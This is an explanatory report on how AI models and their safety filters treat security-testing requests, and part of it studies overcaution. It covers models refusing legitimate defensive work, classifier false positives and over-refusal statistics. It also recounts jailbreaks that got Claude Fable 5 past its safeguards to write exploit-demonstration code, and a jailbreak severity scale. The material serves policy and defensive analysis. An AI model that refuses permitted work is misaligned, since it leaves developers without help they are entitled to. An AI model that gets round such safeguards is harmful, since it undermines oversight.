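### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the increase favours attackers at first and defenders later.

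The argument works with very simple numbers. Take a program with ten flaws, and suppose each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs everything it finds, so an attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. The expected number of these is

10 × p × (1 − p).

If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, and at 50 per cent it has 2.5. At 90 per cent the average falls back to 0.9, because the defender has repaired almost everything the attacker finds.

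The later advantage depends on the defender repairing what it finds and users installing the repair before an attack. If only a share r of the discovered flaws gets repaired in time, the formula becomes

10 × p × (1 − r × p).

The table compares complete repair with a rate of 12 per cent, about the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers have patched.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, all repaired | Usable flaws, 12 per cent repaired |
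|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 90 per cent | 0.9 | 8.0 |

In the right-hand column, more searching keeps helping the attacker, as it does in this model whenever defenders repair less than half of what they find. The 12 per cent figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, since many of the reports are recent and maintainers will repair more of them, but the calculation shows why the backlog matters. Firefox, with over 100 people writing and shipping repairs, is probably close to the middle column, while a library with one volunteer is closer to the right-hand one.

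Changing the model's other assumptions could favor either side. It assumes that the two sides search independently, but if they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who repairs quickly and hurts one who doesn't. It also assumes a fixed number of flaws, although developers add new ones with new code. Finally, it assumes that both sides are equally able, but a developer has the source code and the test machines, and may have access to a stronger AI model.

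### Free fuzzers and open-weight models

One argument against refusing to write malformed inputs is that refusals mostly inconvenience honest developers, because attackers can get these inputs elsewhere. The fuzzers AFL++ and libFuzzer are free, public bug trackers hold thousands of crashing files, and a short script can damage an image in thirty ways. Open-weight models can also write harnesses, as DeepSeek V3.2 did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

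The usual reply is that a tool can be available and still be hard to use. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in one day, and Trail of Bits says that such work once took skilled researchers weeks. The fuzzers were already free, so the model reduced the expertise and time needed to use them. The people who send maintainers reports they can't explain probably couldn't have found those bugs without AI, and the next person in their position could sell a bug instead of reporting it.

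GTG-1002 gives some support to each side. Its operators relied mainly on freely available security tools, which fits the availability argument. But they ran those tools through a commercial model whose owner could watch them and eventually shut down their accounts. They presumably thought the model's skill, or the number of targets it let a few people attack at once, was worth that risk. Open-weight models have improved since then, so a similar group might choose one today.

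How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on what the assistant refuses. For the thirty damaged images, the availability argument seems right, because an attacker loses a few minutes at most. The argument is much weaker for a request to search a large, unfamiliar program for undiscovered flaws, because the exploit benchmarks showed that the strongest models still have an advantage at such work. A refusal could delay an attacker by weeks, but it could delay a maintainer just as long, and the attacker's delay lasts only until an open-weight model can do the job. The delay does the most good when maintainers can use it to repair flaws they already know about, which currently number in the thousands.

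## How AI models and their filters respond to testing requests

Several checks, each run by a different part of the system, can stop the request for thirty damaged images. The model itself may refuse. A classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers, may block the exchange. A weaker model may then answer in place of the one the developer chose, and the company may review her account later. Two testers who both complain that an assistant "refused" may therefore have been stopped by different checks.

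Anthropic has described these checks in enough detail to trace a request through them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 have their own safeguards, which may treat the same test inputs differently.

### Four places where a request can stop

Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and these refusals read like any other answer. They can also be partial. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flat refusals from deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and from generic guidance that omits the details a user would need. A tester notices a flat refusal but may mistake generic guidance for the best the model can do.

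Training a model to refuse more attackers can also make it refuse more developers. On Anthropic's security-related tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The strongest Claude models seem to have less of this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. A tester who uses Fable is therefore probably more likely to trigger the filters than to get a refusal from the model.

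Those filters work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and flags any conversation that seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's together determine whether they are blocked. The filters check answers as well as requests, so they can stop an exchange that began with a harmless request.

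Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training examples towards long sessions in which an AI agent works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible. This could affect testers whose agents write a harness, run a fuzzer and investigate the crashes. Those sessions are also long, and may look more like the training examples than a single request for a generator does.

When the filters block a request to Fable, the user gets a notice, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes little difference for much ordinary testing. Opus 4.8 found 81 per cent of the planted bugs in PBT-Bench, a property-based testing benchmark, when the prompt gave it clear instructions. But Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so it may also refuse.

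Users don't always realise that a different model has handled their request. When Fable 5 returned in July after a short withdrawal, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), an outside benchmark found that the model was the same as before, but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight could easily miss the notice of the switch and blame Fable 5 for a weak test harness.

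The last check happens after the conversation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse and keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use models at least as capable as Fable 5. Users don't see this review unless the company acts on it, for example by closing their account. The review can cover many requests together, which could help distinguish a maintainer who tests one library from someone who collects crashing inputs for dozens of unrelated products.

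### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts security work into four categories by how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

*Prohibited use* covers ransomware and other malware, denial of service, data theft, sabotage of physical equipment, techniques for evading antivirus software, and attacks on the internet's basic infrastructure. The classifiers should block all of it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but prohibits all of them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

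*High-risk dual use* covers security professionals' everyday work that deliberately imitates an attack, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), bug bounties, exploit development and security assessments of industrial control systems. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and who authorised it. It expects to block this category until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust.

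*Low-risk dual use* covers work that tends to help defenders. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and research that tests cryptographic protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

*Benign use* covers secure coding, debugging, repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to study it. The classifiers aren't meant to block any of this, so a block here is usually a false positive.

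Fuzzing and property-based testing do not appear in any of the four categories. Fuzzers come up only in a separate scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. That scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as fuzzers. This suggests that Anthropic sees little added danger in ordinary fuzzing, but the evidence is weak because the scale is for rating jailbreaks rather than testing requests.

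### Where testing requests fall

The list doesn't mention fuzzing, so a tester has to work out which entries come closest. The table shows how the list might apply to a program that generates inputs, a set of inputs, and a single input that triggers a crash.

| Request | Entries that favour allowing it | Entries that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness or generator | Debugging and secure coding (benign); finding faults that other tools can find (low-risk) | Finding faults that other models can't find; abuse of industrial protocols (both high-risk) |
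| Set of malformed inputs | Finding faults that other tools can find; testing TLS for research (both low-risk) | Denial of service, for archive bombs (prohibited); exploitation and authentication bypass, for web injection strings (high-risk) |
| Crash-triggering input for a known fault | Repairing an already identified vulnerability (benign) | Exploit development, including work on memory faults (high-risk); denial of service, if the target is a server (prohibited) |

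A request for a test-input generator should pass a filter easily when the property being tested has nothing to do with security, such as whether converting a list of strings to a line of text and back returns the original list. For a test harness, the outcome depends more on the software being tested. A harness for an image library looks like debugging, but one for a DNS server's message parser shares its subject with attacks on DNS resolvers, which are prohibited. To tell the two apart, a classifier would have to detect that the harness calls a function on the tester's own machine and sends nothing to anyone's server.

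The risk rating of a malformed network message can depend on the protocol. A TLS message with a false length is low-risk if the tester wants it for research. The same defect in a message for Modbus, a protocol that connects factory equipment, could count as abuse of an industrial protocol, which is high-risk. Anthropic has an obvious reason for this, since a crash in a live controller may stop a pump or a production line. But a company that tests its own Modbus parser on a spare computer puts no factory equipment at risk, and the list has no separate entry for that case.

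Crash-triggering inputs are the hardest to classify. A maintainer who wants a regression test for a memory fault is repairing a known vulnerability, which is benign. But writing the input for that test is also an early step in exploit development, and the list doesn't define the point at which debugging becomes exploit development.

Sets of inputs vary most from one item to the next in how suspicious they look. The developer's image with a width of zero should raise no concern. If she also asks for an archive that expands to a petabyte, the request resembles preparation for a denial-of-service attack. A classifier should be less likely to flag an archive that expands to slightly more than her program's limit.

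### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, which is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and much of the low-risk category falls inside the margin.

Anthropic gives two reasons for this margin. Classifiers make mistakes, so one that blocked only the requests it classified as harmful would let some harmful ones through. The margin also limits what many jailbreaks achieve, because someone who gets slightly past the filter gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway and still hasn't reached the material Anthropic most wants to protect.

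Widening a filter's safety margin can block many more legitimate requests. Suppose 50 of 10,000 security-related requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the filter blocks 40 of those 50 and 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, or about 100. With a wide margin, it blocks 49 of the 50 and 5 per cent of the legitimate requests, or about 500. The wider margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests and about 400 more legitimate ones. About nine in ten of the requests it blocks are legitimate, even though it lets 95 per cent of legitimate requests through.

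The trade may well be worthwhile if the nine requests would have produced working exploits, but it is hard to justify for damaged images, which an attacker can make with a short script.

The margin seems to have helped against attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and the model complied with none of them. It also resisted 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These were single-message requests, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in long sessions.

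Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5's sessions fell back to the weaker model. The Hacker News points out that this isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes sessions the filter was right to flag. The figure is also an average across all users, most of whom presumably never do security work. Someone who tests parsers all day could have a much higher share of sessions interrupted.

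Shortly before Fable 5's return, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is when developers write most test harnesses.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

The rules became less strict for testers in September. Anthropic lets everyone who uses Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

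This helps the developer with the image library, who has the source code, but not a hospital that wants to know whether its scanner's software can handle a damaged file and has only the compiled program from the manufacturer. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to examine compiled software.

To measure how the filters affect defenders, Anthropic took a sample of security-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Fable 5.1's filters also caught essentially all of a separate set of harmful examples. The defensive sample probably understates how often all of these filters block testing requests, because it includes only sessions the grader judged purely defensive, and a grader might leave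 out a request for crashing inputs as ambiguous.

The system card also gives new results for Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model must find a fault and take it as far towards an exploit as it can. Finding the fault is close to what a fuzzing request involves. On about 830 entry points, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash in 78.7 per cent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 per cent. Mythos 5.1 was clearly better only at the later stages, taking complete control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

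With safeguards on, Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. In the fuzzing test, the demand for an exploit presumably triggered them, since Fable 5.1 is supposed to allow searching source code for faults. The crash results also suggest that blocking a request for a mere crash protects very little, because Opus 5 finds crashes just as often and its filters trigger less.

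Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions on 9 November. They again share one underlying model, and organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and hands blocked security requests to Opus 4.8. In early tests on Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with security blocks down about 60 per cent and biology blocks down about 40 per cent.

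If those two subjects account for all the blocks, the percentages imply that security made up about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1. Anthropic rounded the figures, so the exact share is uncertain, but the filters evidently blocked security users more than anyone else.

A 60 per cent fall in blocked requests is a large improvement for testers, but it doesn't give the false-positive rate. If Fable 5.1 blocked 50 out of every 1,000 security requests, Fable 5.2 would block about 20, but the percentage doesn't show how many of those 20 came from honest users. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the newly allowed requests were harmless, and Fable 5.1 had been blocking them by mistake or as part of a safety margin.

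### Refusals in a student defence competition

The most detailed study of refusals in security work covers much older models. Campbell and colleagues, all at Scale AI, collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

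The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2 per cent. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama, an open-weight model, 6.6 per cent. The models refused more often when a prompt contained certain words or a claim of permission.

| Prompts | Refused, with | Refused, without |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| Claim of authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
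| Claim of authorisation, among prompts with attack vocabulary | 50.0 per cent | 28.7 per cent |

The vocabulary result matters to testers because several of the study's eleven attack words have everyday meanings in their work. A payload can be the data in a network message, and a dump can be the record of memory a crashed program leaves behind.

However, the words themselves may not have caused the refusals. The researchers describe the prompts without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing prompts by keyword and didn't compare matched pairs. Students who wrote "exploit" were probably asking for different things from students who didn't. The researchers also trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models had refused. A program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one about 83 per cent of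 the time. A program that used only the presence of attack words or claims of authorisation did so 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models therefore seem to have reacted more to the subject of a request than to single words.

The authorisation result has somewhat better support because the researchers also ran an experiment in which a model removed the claims of authorisation and kept the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so training may have taught the models to distrust such claims. Some of the fall could still be chance, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on a second try. The rewriting may also have changed more than the claims.

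The 50 per cent figure, the most striking in the study, is much less reliable because it comes from roughly five refusals in ten prompts. The published percentages imply that about 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary, about 130 contained a claim of authorisation, and only about ten contained both.

The totals are probably also too high. A program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including warnings that something is "potentially harmful", so it could count a full answer as a refusal if it included a warning. When three authors checked 200 answers by hand, they judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the program had counted 50 per cent. Not every request was purely defensive. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, supposedly to train the team.

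Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts into eight types of task, again by keyword. Refusal rates ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8 per cent for system hardening, which means closing off unnecessary ways into a computer. Fuzzing isn't among the eight types. The closest type, vulnerability assessment, had a refusal rate of 22.7 per cent, but it also includes scans of live networks and questions about ready-made attack tools.

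Newer models may treat claims of authorisation differently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and Anthropic considers this a weakness. Someone who claims to maintain the library, truthfully or not, may get more help from such a model than the students did.

### Reports of blocked work in 2026

Complaints about Fable 5 began soon after its release in June. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that security researchers found the filters blocking legitimate prompts, including simple ones such as requests to analyse code. The article describes the filters as based on keywords. They may have seemed that way to users, but Anthropic describes a more elaborate system that uses a probe and a second language model.

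Such complaints show that the filters blocked real work, but not how often, because people seldom write about requests that succeed. They also predate the changes in September and November. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, was more systematic. It sent Fable 5 harmless exam questions from many academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that its results may go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its servers at any time without changing the model. For the same reason, a test-generation script may work one week and fail the next.

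The filters also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to the security filters in a footnote, although the tasks they interrupted had no security content. The two models are otherwise identical, so this comparison is better evidence than user complaints. Developers also run fuzzers and test suites from the command line, so the filters probably hinder that work in a similar way.

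Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing code, reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that almost two-thirds of the solutions to its coding tasks worked, and that the median task took 1.9 minutes, down from 7.2 with Fable 5.1. This gives a rough limit on how much the filters could have interfered, since they can't have blocked most of the work, whichever model completed it.

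None of these measurements counts refusals of fuzzing requests specifically. The studies in which models wrote hundreds of harnesses and property-based tests offer indirect evidence, and Yang and colleagues describe no refusals. But the harness study used models from 2025, before Fable's filters existed. Researchers could measure refusals directly by sending current models the same harness, seed and crash requests for an image library, a DNS server and an industrial controller, and recording which model answered each one.

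## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and tests that prove a patch works

Suppose the image library crashes on a file whose length field gives 500 bytes when only 20 follow. The developer adds a line that rejects the file if the two numbers differ. To show that this repair works, she needs a test that fails on the old version of the library and passes on the new one. The test has to contain a file with a false length, because both versions read an intact image correctly. That file will also crash every unrepaired copy of the library.

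An assistant can't write a test that proves a security patch works without also demonstrating the flaw it fixes. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after researchers got the model to write code that one expert called a patch test and Anthropic called a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

How much a test helps an attacker depends on the repair. The developer's new line already shows which field to falsify, so her test saves an attacker a few minutes at most. Other faults appear only after a particular series of steps, and the repair may be a small change far from the code that reads the input. A test that lists those steps could save an attacker days of work. A project can publish the repair first and keep the test private until most users have updated, but until then, people who maintain their own copies of the code can't use the test to check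 that they applied the repair correctly.

### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

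On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### One piece of code, two descriptions

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

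Katie Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She read the report after Anthropic sent it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the output as scripts that test patches. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws.

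Both descriptions could fit the same file. A script that runs a triggering input on both the old and the repaired code tests the patch, but it also shows how to trigger the fault. "Exploit" can also mean using the flaw to do something further, such as reading private data, which a patch test doesn't need to do. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If she was right, the other people arguing about it couldn't check which description was closer.

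The demonstration was probably simple, because all the other models in Anthropic's tests could match it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. That doesn't prove it was harmless, since some web flaws take only a line of text to exploit.

### The case for the controls

The government said little in public. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the reasoning behind the order was that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

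The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a fuller case. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so if people could easily get past them, the public had access to something close to Mythos 5. On this view, it is little comfort that the first outputs were harmless, because the same technique might work on more dangerous requests.

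There was some evidence that the safeguards could fail. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent sessions within days. Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model perfectly robust, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It called the Amazon finding narrow and initially complained that it had received only "verbal evidence".

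### The case against them

Moussouris argues that defenders repeatedly find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that a model must be able to do all three to be useful to them. Removing the ability to write such tests would make the model worse at repairing software. It would also do little to slow attackers, because she expected many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 within months. She had earlier helped renegotiate export rules on intrusion software that also restricted defensive work. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she calls the result "the model working as intended" and says Anthropic was not paying her.

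Her argument is strong for flaws that a maintainer already knows about, because nobody can properly check a repair without triggering the flaw. It is weaker as a defence of unrestricted searching, because a company could let its model write tests for known flaws and still stop it from looking for unknown ones. Anthropic was already trying to make roughly this distinction.

On 15 June, dozens of security practitioners, including Moussouris, published an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the reported results. They also said Fable 5's filters were so sensitive that they had become a joke among security workers on launch day. CyberScoop adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered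 similar help with finding and patching vulnerabilities.

Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, but the signatories' claim about reproducing the results matches what Anthropic later found. Their broader claim goes too far, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

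Anthropic called the episode a "borderline case", in which the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that Fable 5's filters were supposed to block as part of their safety margin. A safeguard had therefore failed, but it had let through something the company considered unlikely to be dangerous.

That leaves open how much more the technique might have unlocked. Tests on known or planted flaws can't fully settle this, since the concern was about serious flaws that other models would miss. Anthropic says government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is reassuring, though it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.

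CNAS published its analysis while the model was still offline and described the jailbreak's severity as contested. It recommended a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, try them on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk, from fixing one weakness to cutting off public access. In June, the government started with a response close to the strongest of these, and Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Comparing Fable 5's output with that of other models first would have shown whether it added anything.

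### What happened to the filters afterwards

Anthropic added a classifier in response to the Amazon report before Fable 5 returned. It blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time, but it also produces more false positives in everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker.

Yet in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For simple flaws like these, the new classifier may have inconvenienced developers without doing much to hinder attackers. It could still be useful if the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 has abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

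Anthropic partly relaxed its restrictions when it released Fable 5.1 in September, less than three months after the withdrawal. The new filters trigger less often on secure coding and on patching already identified flaws. According to the system card, Anthropic's policy also permits fixes together with the tests that verify them, and inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability. These are close to what Moussouris said the Amazon researchers had obtained, the kind of output that had helped cause the withdrawal.

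Outside testers checked whether this went too far. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with one code file containing a known vulnerability. Fable 5.1 identified vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but it produced no working exploits. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws. Four sessions ended with a complete exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps, and Fable 5.1 produced none alone. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which is plausible for documented flaws but harder to assume for new ones.

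Developers had put commercial pressure on Anthropic to loosen the filters. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Axios reports that some users could expect about 60 per cent fewer security interruptions per session with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 reduced security blocks by about another 60 per cent in November. If both figures applied to the same user, the number left would be

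0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16 for every 100 under Fable 5. The two figures come from different measurements, so this is only a rough guide, but much of the extra caution of July seems to have gone. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation, so a patch test that goes beyond triggering the fault may still run into the filters.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

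| Criterion | Scores high when | Scores low when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools already offer as much |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many tries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

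Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the four scores add up to an initial rating. Assessors can raise this rating if it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A public prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Assessors measure the gain against what attackers already have, including scanners, fuzzers, public exploit frameworks and other AI models. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner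 detects Log4Shell.

The scale rates ways around safeguards, so it doesn't apply when a maintainer's request for a patch test isn't blocked. If someone got such a test past a filter, the rating would depend mainly on how hard the fault was to trigger by other means. A fuzzer finds a fault by producing an input that triggers it, and that input is also the main part of the patch test. A model that then writes a similar input adds nothing, so the rating would be CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would get the same rating, since every model tested could match the demonstration.

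This result is convenient for Anthropic, which published the scale just after a dispute over its own model. The rule about capability gain is also risky, because assessors who try a new technique only on easy targets will see no gain and may stop before learning that it works on hard ones. In June, CNAS proposed its own four criteria, including how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether attackers can get it elsewhere. But CNAS has no rule that a low result on one criterion decides the outcome, so a technique that worked across many subjects could still count as serious.

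A patch test can also help an attacker when the fault has already been publicly repaired. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview triggered at least ten faults that GPT-5.5 did not, although both models had the patches. If Mythos Preview had written tests for those faults, they could have given an attacker something new while users were still installing the update.

The gap is wider for faults that nobody has reported. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A test for one of those bugs could score well above zero on the scale, and assessors can raise the rating further if the flaw is critical and the software is widely used. The maintainer would need the same test to check the repair before anyone else learned of the flaw.

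## Deciding by the content of the request

Anthropic's four categories weigh attackers' gains against defenders' gains, but only for whole kinds of work, such as exploit development. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes a framework, proposed in February 2026, that weighs them for each request. The framework rates the request's technical substance and ignores the user's stated reason.

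Irregular's main example is a pair of requests that differ only in their stated purpose. Both ask an AI agent to search a company's cloud storage for credentials, copy them, and delete the logs that recorded the activity. Three frontier models refused one request and complied with the other, although the agent would do the same damage in both cases. Campbell and colleagues, however, found that students who claimed authorisation got more refusals. Under the framework, both of Irregular's requests get the same ratings and therefore the same decision.

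### Five ratings

| Dimension | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, primary execution |
| Risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Low, medium, high |
| Technical complexity | The security experience that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years), practitioner (3–10 years), expert (over 10 years) |
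| Defensive benefit | How much the answer improves the protection of the user or the user's organisation | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

Raters judge how much the answer would contribute to a complete attack, considering the steps that would remain. Risk depends on how bad and how likely the harm would be, how far it could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and whether defenders would notice. Complexity refers to the answer, regardless of what the user already knows. A simple answer adds little to what an internet search would provide.

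How often people make a request mainly indicates how many honest users a refusal would inconvenience. Rarity is only a weak sign of bad intent, because administrators do some legitimate jobs just once a year.

Security experts built the framework by writing requests, rating them, and looking for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. When they found such a pair, they worked out what distinguished the two requests and added that distinction to the framework. Irregular presents the result as structured expert judgement, not objective measurement.

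Requests that involve the same technique can get different ratings because their targets differ. Standard catalogues of attack techniques classify instructions for making a program start automatically the same way whether they are for a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. The framework rates the Cisco request higher in risk and complexity and lower in frequency, since fewer people have an ordinary reason to make it and security software is less likely to notice the result. By the same reasoning, a harness for an image library and one for an industrial controller could get different ratings even if their code were nearly identical.

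### From ratings to a decision

A company turns the ratings into decisions with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The strictest published tree uses only two of the five dimensions. It allows a request if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, and refuses all other requests.

Taken literally, the strict policy would have an assistant refuse to convert a folder of JPG pictures to PNG. The framework lists that task as an example of negligible defensive benefit because it has nothing to do with security. To avoid such refusals, a company would have to apply the policy only to requests that an earlier filter had flagged as security-related. Irregular doesn't recommend the policy and expects it to block many useful defensive requests.

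A more permissive tree uses all five dimensions. In the published examples, it allows medium-risk requests that contribute meaningfully to an attack, even uncommon ones, when the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It refuses a high-risk request with expert complexity and negligible benefit. A third tree, between the two in strictness, allows some medium-risk requests of significant benefit only if legitimate users make them often.

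### Four testing requests

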